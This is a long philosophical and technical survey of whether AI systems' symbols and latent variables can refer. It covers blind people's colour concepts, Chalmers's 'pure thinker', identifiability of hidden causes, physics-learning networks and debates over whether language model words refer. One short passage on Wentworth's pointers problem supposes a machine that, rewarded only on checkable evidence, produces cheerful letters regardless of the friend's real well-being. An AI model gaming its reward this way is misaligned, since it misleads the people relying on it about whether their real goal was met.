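Blind people also learn a lot about colour and seeing. Kim and colleagues describe work by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman with a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colours belong to physical things and not to thoughts, and that only eyes can detect them. She also understood that someone can look without seeing. Blind adults know that orange is more like red than like blue. In one study, most blind adults could name the usual colours of fruit and vegetables, but according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, they did not use colour when sorting these foods into groups.

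Some of this knowledge extends to things participants have never heard of. In a later study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, people heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* reports that blind and sighted people gave the same answers, which they could not have remembered from anyone's description.

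Blind and sighted people agree even more closely on verbs of seeing. Both groups think of staring as intense and prolonged and of peeking as brief, and both distinguish a flash from a steady glow. When they judged the meanings of words such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle", the two groups' judgements correlated at 0.90. Lewis and colleagues found that their program's results correlated at 0.63 with the blind participants' judgements and at 0.59 with the sighted participants'. Word patterns therefore contain much of this information, though people seem to learn more from language than the program did.

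These experiments measure knowledge rather than reference, but the participants' mistakes are also evidence about reference. A blind participant who says that hippos have fur is wrong about hippos, so her word "hippo" refers to them even though nothing fits her description of a huge, furry animal that lives in African rivers. Similarly, Kelli could ask about something's colour although she had no detector for colour. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that definitions can't fully convey a sensation, such as a colour or smell, to someone who has never had it. That may limit what a blind person understands by "red", but other people's use of the word can still give it a referent.

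### A thinker without senses

Blind people can touch and hear, so these studies can't establish whether someone with no senses could think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2023) argues that such a thinker is possible. He rejects what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could. To give the thesis its best chance, he counts something as sensing if it involves input from the environment, sensory experience, or picture-like representation.

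Chalmers uses the term "pure thinker" for a being that thinks but has never had any senses and has no mental imagery. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

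No human being seems to have been a pure thinker. Chalmers knows of nobody born without any working sense, including the sense of their own body, and thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. But he argues that a pure thinker is possible in principle. We can conceive of an artificial system that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers holds that if we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise.

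One such reason would be a discovery that thinking is a process that requires senses, much as we discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers finds no good evidence for this. Barsalou and Prinz hold that all human concepts come from perception, but even Barsalou allows that machines might have concepts of another kind. Putnam and Burge showed that some thoughts depend on the thinker's surroundings, but this doesn't show that the thought that two plus two is four depends on them.

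According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could have concepts of itself, thinking, numbers, objects, causes and laws. With these it could think about the outside world, supposing for example that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by a certain law. But it could not fully grasp what red or pain is, or what it is to dance, and it could not point something out as "this". It also could not think of Barack Obama or water as we do, because that seems to require a connection to them. At most it could think of a person with certain characteristics.

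This makes a pure thinker much like someone who knows only the structure of the world, and Newman argued that such a person knows almost nothing about it. Chalmers avoids the worst of that objection by giving the thinker a concept of causation as well as logic and mathematics. We can still ask what makes this concept refer to causation, since the thinker has never observed a cause outside its own mind. Chalmers suggests that such concepts get their content from their role in the thinker's reasoning, but he does not work this out in detail here.

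A pure thinker could refer to much more if it had language. Chalmers imagines one that can understand and produce text, which it receives directly, without hearing or seeing it. When it reads that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president of the United States until 2017, it can begin to think about Obama himself, as we do about people we know only from newspapers. Obama affected the people who wrote about him, and their words affect the thinker. A physical duplicate on Twin Earth would use "water" for the other liquid, because its texts come from people who drink that liquid. The thinker could also learn to use the word "red" by relying on others, though without the understanding that comes from seeing red.

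Chalmers defines sensing broadly enough to include receiving text, so this second thinker is not a counterexample to the sense-thought thesis. The example does show how a thinker might be able to refer to things through language alone. Chalmers does not claim that existing language models think, only that their lack of senses would not prevent them from thinking.

### Whether meaning can come from manipulating symbols

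Harnad would say that the arithmetic example assumes what Chalmers needs to prove. A program can print a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but Searle in his room could produce the same proof without knowing what the symbols mean. If we add that the system judges that there are infinitely many primes, we assume that its symbols already mean something. Chalmers can answer that he is asking only whether thinking requires senses, not whether running a program is enough for thinking. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how a pure thinker's symbols could acquire their meaning.

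Harnad has kept his view since chatbots arrived. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argues that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it writes, because nothing connects its words directly to their referents through perception and action. He admits that its abilities surprised him, and suggests that it benefits from the perceptions of the people who wrote its training text. He and Chalmers thus agree that language can pass on a connection to the world, but disagree about whether the recipient also needs some direct connections of its own. Studies of blind people can't settle this, because they show that someone can understand some words without perceiving their referents, which Harnad never denied.

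Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that a computer would need more than senses to give its symbols meaning. He argues against the view that the mind is just a computer manipulating symbols. If those symbols have meaning from the start, he says, computation can't explain how they got it, and their meaning must be innate. If they start out meaningless, the computer has to acquire their meanings. Causal connections with the world aren't enough for this, because the word "gold" is causally connected with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with gold. Drawing on Kripke and Putnam, Müller argues that only a speaker's intention to refer to the metal picks out the right connection, and that a system whose symbols mean nothing has no intentions.

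Müller thinks that even Searle's story makes the task look too easy. The man in the room understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language, and may want to learn it. A computer that only manipulates symbols has none of these advantages, and adding cameras would not give it any desires. Müller suggests that desire may be the difference between people and such a computer.

Kripke's account poses a difficulty for the idea that a machine could learn to refer to Obama just by reading about him, because the machine would have to intend to use the name as other people do. Chalmers can take that intention for granted because he assumes that his reader already thinks, but someone who wants to explain how a machine could begin to refer to things has to explain the intention too.

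Müller's argument has less force against Harnad, whose detectors do not work by manipulating symbols, and Müller allows that a system that is only partly computational might acquire meaning. Müller also overlooks the possibility that a function could take the place of an intention. If feedback trains a detector to respond to horses, it may acquire the function of indicating horses, although the learner never intended to refer to them. This is enough only if functions can single out one cause among many, which proponents of teleosemantics disagree about in the case of the magnetic bacterium.

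## Learned variables that stand for hidden quantities

Harnad's detectors learn from things that people can see, but scientists often have to infer a cause from its effects alone. Statisticians do this with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model infers to explain the data. For example, a psychologist may notice that people who do well on one verbal test tend to do well on others, and explain this by a latent variable called verbal ability. Neural networks also form such variables during training, without anyone naming them. Before asking whether such a variable stands for a real hidden cause, we need to know whether the same data could have produced a quite different one.

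### Two heaters in a sealed box

Suppose a sealed box contains two heaters, and we can read only two thermometers on its outside. Let z₁ and z₂ be the heaters' outputs and x₁ and x₂ the thermometers' readings, all measured from their averages. Each thermometer responds twice as strongly to the nearer heater:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ + noise

x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂ + noise

Statisticians write this as x = Az + noise, where A is the table of coefficients. A model that receives only the readings has to work out both A and z. But it could use two other variables instead:

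u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Apart from the √2, u is the heaters' total output and v is the difference between them. If we plot the two outputs on a graph, changing from z₁ and z₂ to u and v turns the axes through 45 degrees. In terms of the new variables, the readings are:

x₁ = (3u − v)/√2 + noise

x₂ = (3u + v)/√2 + noise

For example, if z₁ is 3 and z₂ is 1, the first model predicts readings of 7 and 5, ignoring noise. In the second model, u is 4/√2 and v is −2/√2, which gives the same readings.

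Assuming that the hidden causes z₁ and z₂ are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help us predict the other, is not enough to reject u and v if both causes follow the same bell curve. In that case, u and v are also independent and follow that curve. On a graph, the pairs of outputs form a round cloud that looks the same however we turn the axes. The two models therefore give every possible set of readings the same probability, so we cannot choose between them, however much data we collect.

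A latent variable is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as relabelling or rescaling. Swapping the heaters' labels or measuring their output in different units is harmless, but rotating the axes is not, because neither u nor v is the output of a single heater.

The bell curve causes the trouble. Suppose instead that each heater is randomly on (+1) or off (−1). Then v is 0 when both are in the same state, and u is 0 when they differ. So u and v are no longer independent, and a modeller who assumes independent causes can reject them. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that when the data are sums of independent causes, without noise, we can identify the causes up to their order and scale as long as at most one follows a bell curve.

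### When effects are not simple sums

Hidden causes rarely combine by simple addition. The brightness of a point in a photograph, for example, depends in a complicated way on the lighting, the object's shape and the camera's position. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that if causes may combine in any way at all, assuming they are independent is far too weak to identify them, because we can construct independent "causes" for any data.

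With the two thermometers, we can let the first supposed cause be the first thermometer's reading. We then take all the occasions when the first thermometer gives that reading, and rank the second thermometer's readings on those occasions from lowest to highest. The second supposed cause is the place of the second thermometer's current reading in this ranking. Every place is equally common whatever the first thermometer reads, so the two supposed causes are independent. Together they also determine both readings exactly. But neither corresponds to either heater, and starting from the second thermometer would have given a different pair.

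In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) extended the problem to neural networks that learn from unlabelled data. Researchers had hoped that these networks would form disentangled representations, in which each variable stands for one factor that varies in the world, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the networks and the data. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets would produce the same data, and each variable in these sets can mix all the original factors.

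They also trained more than 12,000 networks by the leading methods of the time. The methods mostly had the statistical effects their designers intended, but without labels the researchers could not tell which networks had separated the factors well. This is close to Newman's objection that structure alone fits too many things, and the solution is again to add assumptions about the hidden causes.

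### Labels, time and interventions

Three kinds of extra information can make the heaters' outputs identifiable even if both follow bell curves. The first is a label, such as the season of each reading. Suppose the first heater's output has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 in summer and 4 in winter, while the second's is always 1. The covariance of u and v, which is zero if they are independent, is half the difference between the heaters' variances. It is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 in summer but (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in winter. A modeller who assumes the causes are independent in both seasons can therefore reject u and v as the causes. In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem, Diederik Kingma and colleagues proved a similar result for more complicated combinations of causes, provided the label affects the causes in enough different ways.

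The order of the readings can also help to show which quantities are separate causes. If the first heater's output changes slowly and the second's changes quickly, the total output at one moment helps to predict the difference between the outputs at the next. We wouldn't expect this if the total and the difference were separate causes. But if both heaters change at the same rate, the order doesn't help in this way.

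The third is intervention. If someone holds the first heater's output steady, only z₂ varies, but u and v both vary. Anyone who knows that this action affects only one cause can reject u and v as the separate causes. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proved in 2023 that data from such interventions can identify hidden causes under certain assumptions about how the causes produce the data. Historians studying Napoleon cannot intervene on him, so they have to rely on other assumptions.

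None of this information comes from the thermometers. The modeller has to know, or guess, that the season affects the heaters separately or that the switch controls only one of them.

### What predicting the next word can identify

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A typical model turns the preceding text c into a vector f(c) and has another vector g(w) for each possible next word w. The better the two vectors match, the more probable the word. For any two words w and w₀:

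log [P(w | c) / P(w₀ | c)] = f(c) · (g(w) − g(w₀))

The left side compares the two words' probabilities, and the dot on the right means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Each comparison is a linear equation about f(c). If the vectors have 1,000 entries and the words are varied enough, 1,000 comparisons determine f(c), given the word vectors. A second model that gives every word the same probability as the first does must satisfy the same equations with its own vectors, so its vector for any text is M f(c), where M is a table of coefficients that is the same for every text. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved a theorem of this kind in 2021.

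The theorem shows that the two models' vectors carry the same information. It doesn't show that any entry stands for a single hidden cause, because M could rotate the axes by any angle. Hidden causes are not part of the theorem, but Yuhang Liu, Dong Gong and colleagues added them in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025). They assumed that a set of hidden concepts generates the text, and concluded that a model's vectors approximately encode how probable each concept is given the text, again up to a linear change like M.

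Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that even when two models' predictions are almost the same, their vectors can be very different.

### The Sun and Mars seen from Earth

Several research groups have tested whether networks form variables for known physical quantities. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Iten, Metger and colleagues built a network called SciNet. One part compresses observations into a few latent variables, and another makes predictions from those variables alone.

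In one test, the researchers simulated weekly observations of the Sun and Mars during the lifetime of Copernicus, who proposed that the planets circle the Sun. They gave SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth in one week and trained it to predict them for up to 50 weeks ahead. SciNet had two latent variables and could update them each week only by adding a fixed amount to each. Its typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle. The researchers found that the two variables represented combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although the data contained only angles seen from Earth.

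The restriction on updates explains most of this result. Seen from Earth, Mars moves unevenly against the stars and sometimes goes backwards, so adding the same amount every week can't predict its direction. Seen from the Sun, Earth and Mars both advance by a fixed amount each week, because the researchers simulated circular orbits at constant speed. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) notes that the test assumes hidden quantities that change uniformly over time.

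This assumption was not enough to separate the two planets, because if two angles advance steadily, so do their sum and difference. SciNet stored mixtures of the two angles, just as a model of the box might use u and v. It had found the right pair of hidden quantities but had not given each its own variable.

In another test, SciNet received 50 positions of a swinging pendulum and had to predict its position at other times. This time it separated the hidden quantities, with one latent variable tracking the strength of the restoring force and another tracking the damping that makes the swings die away. A third stayed almost constant. The researchers had varied force and damping independently, and their training method favoured independent variables. Other features of the network or its training must also have helped, because Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows that independence alone isn't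 enough.

### Weighing the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to infer masses, which no one can read directly off a planet's path. They used NASA's positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained their model on the first 30 years and tested it on the last three. NASA calculates such positions by fitting a model of gravity to observations, so the data are not purely observational.

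The network had one adjustable number for each body and a component that computed the interaction between each pair. To predict a body's acceleration, it added up the body's interactions and divided the total by the body's number. This is Newton's second law, with the interactions as forces and the number as mass. The researchers also built in his third law, that two bodies act on each other with equal and opposite forces, so if one of the two accelerates one-third as much as the other, it must have three times the mass.

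These laws determine the masses only relative to one another, because doubling every mass and every force would not change any acceleration. The researchers therefore fixed the Sun's value at 1. The other values then differed from the known masses by about 9.1 per cent on average.

Next they ran a program that searches for simple formulas that fit the forces the network had computed. The best was Newton's law of gravitation, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When they replaced the network's force component with this formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to about 1.6 per cent.

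The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons. The Sun pulls harder on a heavier body, but that body is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. A body's mass therefore affects only the motion of other bodies. Mercury has no moon, so the data contain very little information about its mass, and the network's number for Mercury depends only weakly on the true value.

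The experiment shows that a network can find the values of hidden quantities, but the researchers had already given it variables for them. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their method depended on Newton's second and third laws and other prior knowledge. In terms of Lewis's theory, they supplied most of the description that defines "mass" and "force", and the network found what fits it.

### Good orbits without Newton

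Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a network much less help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions.

Astronomers could once predict orbits well without knowing about gravity. Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Newton later explained this by a force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer was more like Kepler or Newton by training it briefly on a new task and examining how it generalised. A network that already represents the planets' masses, velocities and relative positions should easily learn simple functions of them, but the transformer did not. It often treated similar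 physical situations as different and different ones as similar.

The researchers then trained it to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of the planet's mass and not on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

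Neural networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves. But when researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, and the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves requires only part of the information about the board. If such a network has a variable for a hidden state, that variable may stand for something coarser than the board position, such as the set of legal moves.

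Two follow-ups in 2026 disagree about why the network failed on the planets. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network began training with no information that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it never fully learned the order. Since gravity depends on distance, a network with a poor map of space can hardly compute it.

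Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received. They tested for hidden quantities with probes, simple models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity.

| Past positions available | Fit of a probe for force (R²) | Fit of a probe for the ellipse (R²) |
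|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An R² of 1 means a perfect fit. Given two past positions, the network seems to have computed the force, as Newton would. Given 100, it seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler would, and its long-range predictions were more accurate. Over a short interval, a planet's next position depends on its present position, its velocity and the force on it. Two positions give the present position and velocity, so the network has to work out the force. When it has a long stretch of the orbit, it can continue the curve. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, compares continuing the curve to the way people can judge where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations.

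Their test was easier than the original in one important way, because every planet circled a star of the same mass. A planet's position alone therefore determined the force per unit of its mass. If the star's mass had varied, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not have been enough to find the force.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that Vafa and colleagues' test destroyed what it was meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a probe that left the network unchanged. The probe's estimates of force correlated at 0.91 with the true values in 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw positions. After further training on forces, the network's own answers had a correlation of only 0.05. This training used stars of only one mass, and the network lost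 some of its information about speed and distance in the process.

This is a good reason not to treat failure after further training as proof that a network never represented force. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network used force to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that a probe may read several hidden states from a network but can't show which of them the network uses. In Liu and colleagues' table, for example, a probe could read force fairly well even from the network that apparently fitted ellipses, presumably because the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it largely determine the force.

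The researchers' built-in assumptions explain most of the differences between these results. Lemos and colleagues' network had to use forces and masses to make any prediction, and SciNet had to use quantities that change steadily. Vafa and colleagues' transformer could predict orbits in many ways, and nothing in its training favoured Newton's. More data or larger networks may not solve this on their own. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five network designs on eight kinds of physical system, and found that larger models and more complex data helped in some conditions but not reliably in unfamiliar ones.

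### When two learners share a hidden variable

Two learners with the same data may form different latent variables, as the models of the heaters show. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, and so could be worked out from it. They assume that both learners assign the same probabilities to all observations but may explain them differently.

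Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

1. *Mediation.* Given the latent variable, the parts of the data are independent. Once we know the bias, the morning's tosses tell us nothing more about the afternoon's.
2. *Redundancy.* Each part of the data is enough to determine the variable. We can estimate the bias closely from either session alone.

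Suppose that a second learner explains the tosses with another variable, M, which also makes the two sessions independent. By the theorem, the bias must be a function of M. The proof is short if we treat the conditions as exact. By redundancy, we can calculate the bias from either session's tosses alone. Given M, anything we calculate from the morning's tosses is independent of anything we calculate from the afternoon's. So given M, the bias is independent of itself, which is possible only if M determines the bias.

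Redundancy is also necessary for such a guarantee. The second learner could have used the full list of morning tosses as M, because once we know that list, the afternoon tosses add no information about the morning ones. It could also have used the list of afternoon tosses. A variable that is a function of M whichever M the learner uses must therefore be a function of each list separately. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

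The heaters fail this test because neither thermometer alone determines the output of either heater, so two learners can easily disagree about what is in the box. Thomson's ratio of mass to charge does much better, because each of his tubes gave roughly the same value. Many past events do badly because they left only one trace. If Napoleon mentioned a passing thought in only one letter, no other part of the data determines what it was.

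Natural latents replace Lewis's distinction between natural and arbitrary properties with a statistical condition that learners can check. But the learners must still agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide them into parts, which is a demanding requirement for a person and a machine that receive different data.

Wentworth came to these questions partly through what he called the pointers problem in a 2020 essay. People's goals are mostly about latent variables in their models of the world, not about what they observe. Someone who wants a friend abroad to be well wants more than cheerful letters. To give a machine this goal, we would have to specify what in the machine's model, or in the world, corresponds to the friend's well-being. If we reward the machine only for evidence we can check, it may learn to produce cheerful letters whether or not the friend is well.

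A natural latent would help here. If the friend's well-being shows in many separate ways, a machine that explains the same evidence should have variables from which we could calculate that well-being. But the theorem guarantees only that some function for doing so exists, and we would still have to find it. Some goals also concern things that do not exist. If a machine's owner wants to please a tree spirit, the machine has no correct variable to use.

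### Matching words with pictures

Researchers can compare whole systems of representations instead of single variables. In a network trained on text, the vector for "dog" is closer to the vector for "wolf" than to the one for "banana". In a network trained on images, the vectors for pictures of dogs are likewise closer to those for pictures of wolves than to those for pictures of bananas. If the similarities in the two networks agree well enough, researchers should be able to work out which words go with which pictures without seeing a word and a picture together.

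Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested this idea in 2020 with vectors for several hundred everyday concepts. They scored each pairing of words with image concepts by how well the similarities among the words agreed with the similarities among the paired image concepts. Pairings with more correct matches tended to score higher, so a learner could in principle use the score to search for the correct pairing.

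The search is difficult because even ten words and ten pictures can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, developed better ways to search and tested many existing networks on four sets of images. They recovered matches for many groups of concepts and built an image classifier that performed better than chance without any labelled images. They also developed a way to choose groups of concepts that are likely to match, so their successes don't show that every group would match.

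These experiments are relevant to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. They suggested that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data the networks are trained on. They found that the representations of better language models matched those of vision models more closely in which items were most alike. The match was still low, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

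Later tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one network to another without any paired examples, though both networks had learned from text. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that some common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the representations still partly matched in which items were close neighbours.

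Matching keeps the relations between words fixed, unlike Putnam's permutation argument, so most reassignments of referents fit badly. But matching words to pictures only translates one set of internal symbols into another, and something must still make the vector for a picture of a dog refer to dogs. Matching also helps less with unobservable things, since an image network has no photographs of electrons to match with "electron". At best, one could locate the word through its relations to words that have pictures.

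### Identified variables that refer to nothing

A model's latent variable may not refer to anything, even if it is identifiable and every other learner would form the same one. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who warned in 1984 that researchers name latent variables and then treat them as real things. He thought that the term "verbal ability", when used for whatever certain tests have in common, is "nothing more than a shorthand" for the correlations between the tests. But he allowed that scientists with a theory may use a latent variable to stand for something the theory describes.

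Everitt's warning goes too far for the heaters, which exist and warm the thermometers whether or not anyone has a model of them. But he is right that a good statistical fit doesn't establish that a hidden cause exists. Suppose a modeller gives a program the path of Mercury and assumes that Newton's laws are exact and that one planet, Vulcan, at a certain distance from the Sun, causes the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit. The data would then determine Vulcan's mass. The variable for that mass would be identifiable, and any other program with the same assumptions would compute the same value, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Identifiability is always relative to assumptions, which may be false.

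An identified variable may also fit several real things equally well. Two hidden abilities might affect two exam scores with the same coefficients that relate the heaters to the thermometers. A program given only the numbers would form the same variables in both cases, and nothing in its calculations would make them stand for heat rather than ability.

SciNet's Mars experiment is a real case of this kind. Its "observations" of Mars came from a simulation, so no light from Mars affected them. Real sightings that happened to give the same numbers would have produced exactly the same network. On a causal theory, that network's variables might have referred to the angles of real planets, but the actual network's variables refer at most to quantities in a computer program. The researchers can interpret them as angles of Earth and Mars, but then the reference comes from the researchers.

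The numbers in Lemos and colleagues' network more plausibly refer to real planets, because the network's data derive from observations of them. The number for Jupiter depends on Jupiter's pull on its moons, so it is causally connected to Jupiter's mass, but also to NASA's telescopes and to the model that NASA fitted to their data. A supporter of teleosemantics would explain why the number represents the mass and not one of these other causes by appealing to the number's function. Training kept changes to the number that made the network's predictions of the moons' motion more accurate, and these usually brought the number closer to Jupiter's real mass.

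## Whether the words of language models refer

Lemos and colleagues' network learned from the positions of real planets. A text-trained model learns from sentences that people have written, and it produces more sentences. Suppose someone asks such a model about Napoleon's last campaign and it produces these three:

1. Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo.
2. Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo.
3. Colonel Armand Vessoulin lost an arm at Waterloo.

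Suppose a language model writes two sentences about Napoleon, and the second mentions a Colonel Vessoulin, whom the model made up. We would normally call the first sentence true and the second false, but they can be true or false of Napoleon only if "Napoleon" refers to him. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, imagine a model that writes a biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, getting some things right and others wrong. If "Peano" in that biography refers to nobody, we can't say which parts are false.

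Whether a model's words refer is a different question from whether the model itself refers to anything. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who points out "that deerhound" when the dog is a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound, though the word "deerhound" refers to dogs of another breed. Most of the dispute about language models is only about the words.

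### An octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, and its small talk is convincing. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never been on land and doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" stand for.

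Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Words have meaning because speakers use them to communicate about things outside language.
2. To learn what a word means, a learner must therefore learn how its form (the letters or sounds) relates to something outside language.
3. A text-trained model receives only forms.
4. Forms alone do not reveal this relation, so the model cannot learn what words mean.

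Language models now give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks, which the octopus could not do. That does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, since a learner might answer well without knowing what the words stand for. But their conclusion is about learning, and as Mandelkern and Linzen note, they did not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful language. To show that its words don't refer, we would need the further premise that a word refers only if whoever produces it knows what it means. Putnam's use of "elm" counts against this premise, since he could not tell an elm from a beech and yet his word referred to elms.

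Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the first step in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that a word's meaning lies largely in how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. A model can learn many such relations from text, for example that emperors rule and that rulers can lose power.

This view works best for logical words. It implies that someone means *and* by "and" if she infers "A and B" from "A" together with "B", and infers each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, whether 1 stands for a high voltage or a bright lamp. The pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the things "and" joins already express something true or false. Newman similarly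 objected to Russell that many unrelated things can share a structure.

Names are an even harder problem for Piantadosi and Hill. Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth connect "water" with the same other concepts, yet their words refer to different liquids. So even if relations among concepts give the model's sentences some meaning, they don't explain why the first sentence is about Napoleon. They explain "Vessoulin" better, because it can be related to concepts of officers and battles without referring to anything.

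### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that words need a connection to the world, but argue that a model's training text may already supply it. They compare two copies of one sentence. At a picnic, ants happen to form a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but the trail isn't about anyone. Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. He had never heard of Peano until he read a very short and mistaken article about him. Luke has still said something false about Peano, although the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

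Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because they describe a different man. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the difference lies in the word's history. As in Kripke's theory, Luke's use of "Peano" traces back through the article and earlier writers to Peano himself. The ants' trail has no such history. Suppose a model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same sentence. Its input was more than a string of letters, because people had used that string to refer to Peano. This history exists whether or not the model has access to it, just as Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke is wrong about who the chain starts with.

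Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to our community of speakers in the way that Luke does. They count its ability to hold an ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does, but they do not claim to have proved that its words refer. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages on it. When Izzy writes about Peano, most people would presumably say that he refers to Peano. But like Chalmers's thinker who reads about Obama, Izzy already has a mind, so we can't conclude from his case whether a system without desires or intentions could also refer to Peano.

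### What a word's history leaves open

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that a word's history cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. He says that to explain something, we have to explain why it happened rather than something else. Suppose John develops paresis, a complication of syphilis, while José and Maryan do not. If John was the only one of the three with untreated syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis and they didn't. It would not explain why John developed paresis and another patient with untreated syphilis didn't.

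The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O on Earth rather than to XYZ, since only H₂O was around when people on Earth used the word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen, because every sample of water anyone has talked about also contained oxygen.

Deference to experts doesn't easily explain why "water" refers to H₂O. Chemists sometimes use the word strictly for H₂O, but they also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory the composition they expect varies with the experiment. Other speakers would have to defer to some of these uses and ignore the rest. Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain this selective deference without mentioning speakers' beliefs or abilities.

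This is a version of the qua problem, and it also arises for the names of people, since Napoleon's left hand was present whenever Napoleon was. Ostertag is right that contact with the referent is not enough. But people evidently solved the problem for "water" and "Napoleon" long before language models existed, perhaps by thinking of one as a liquid and the other as a man. Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to the history of how people have *referred* with a word, which includes whatever they did to single out its referent. A model might only need to inherit the result. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can intend to refer, or if borrowing a word doesn't require deferring to other speakers, but he doubts both.

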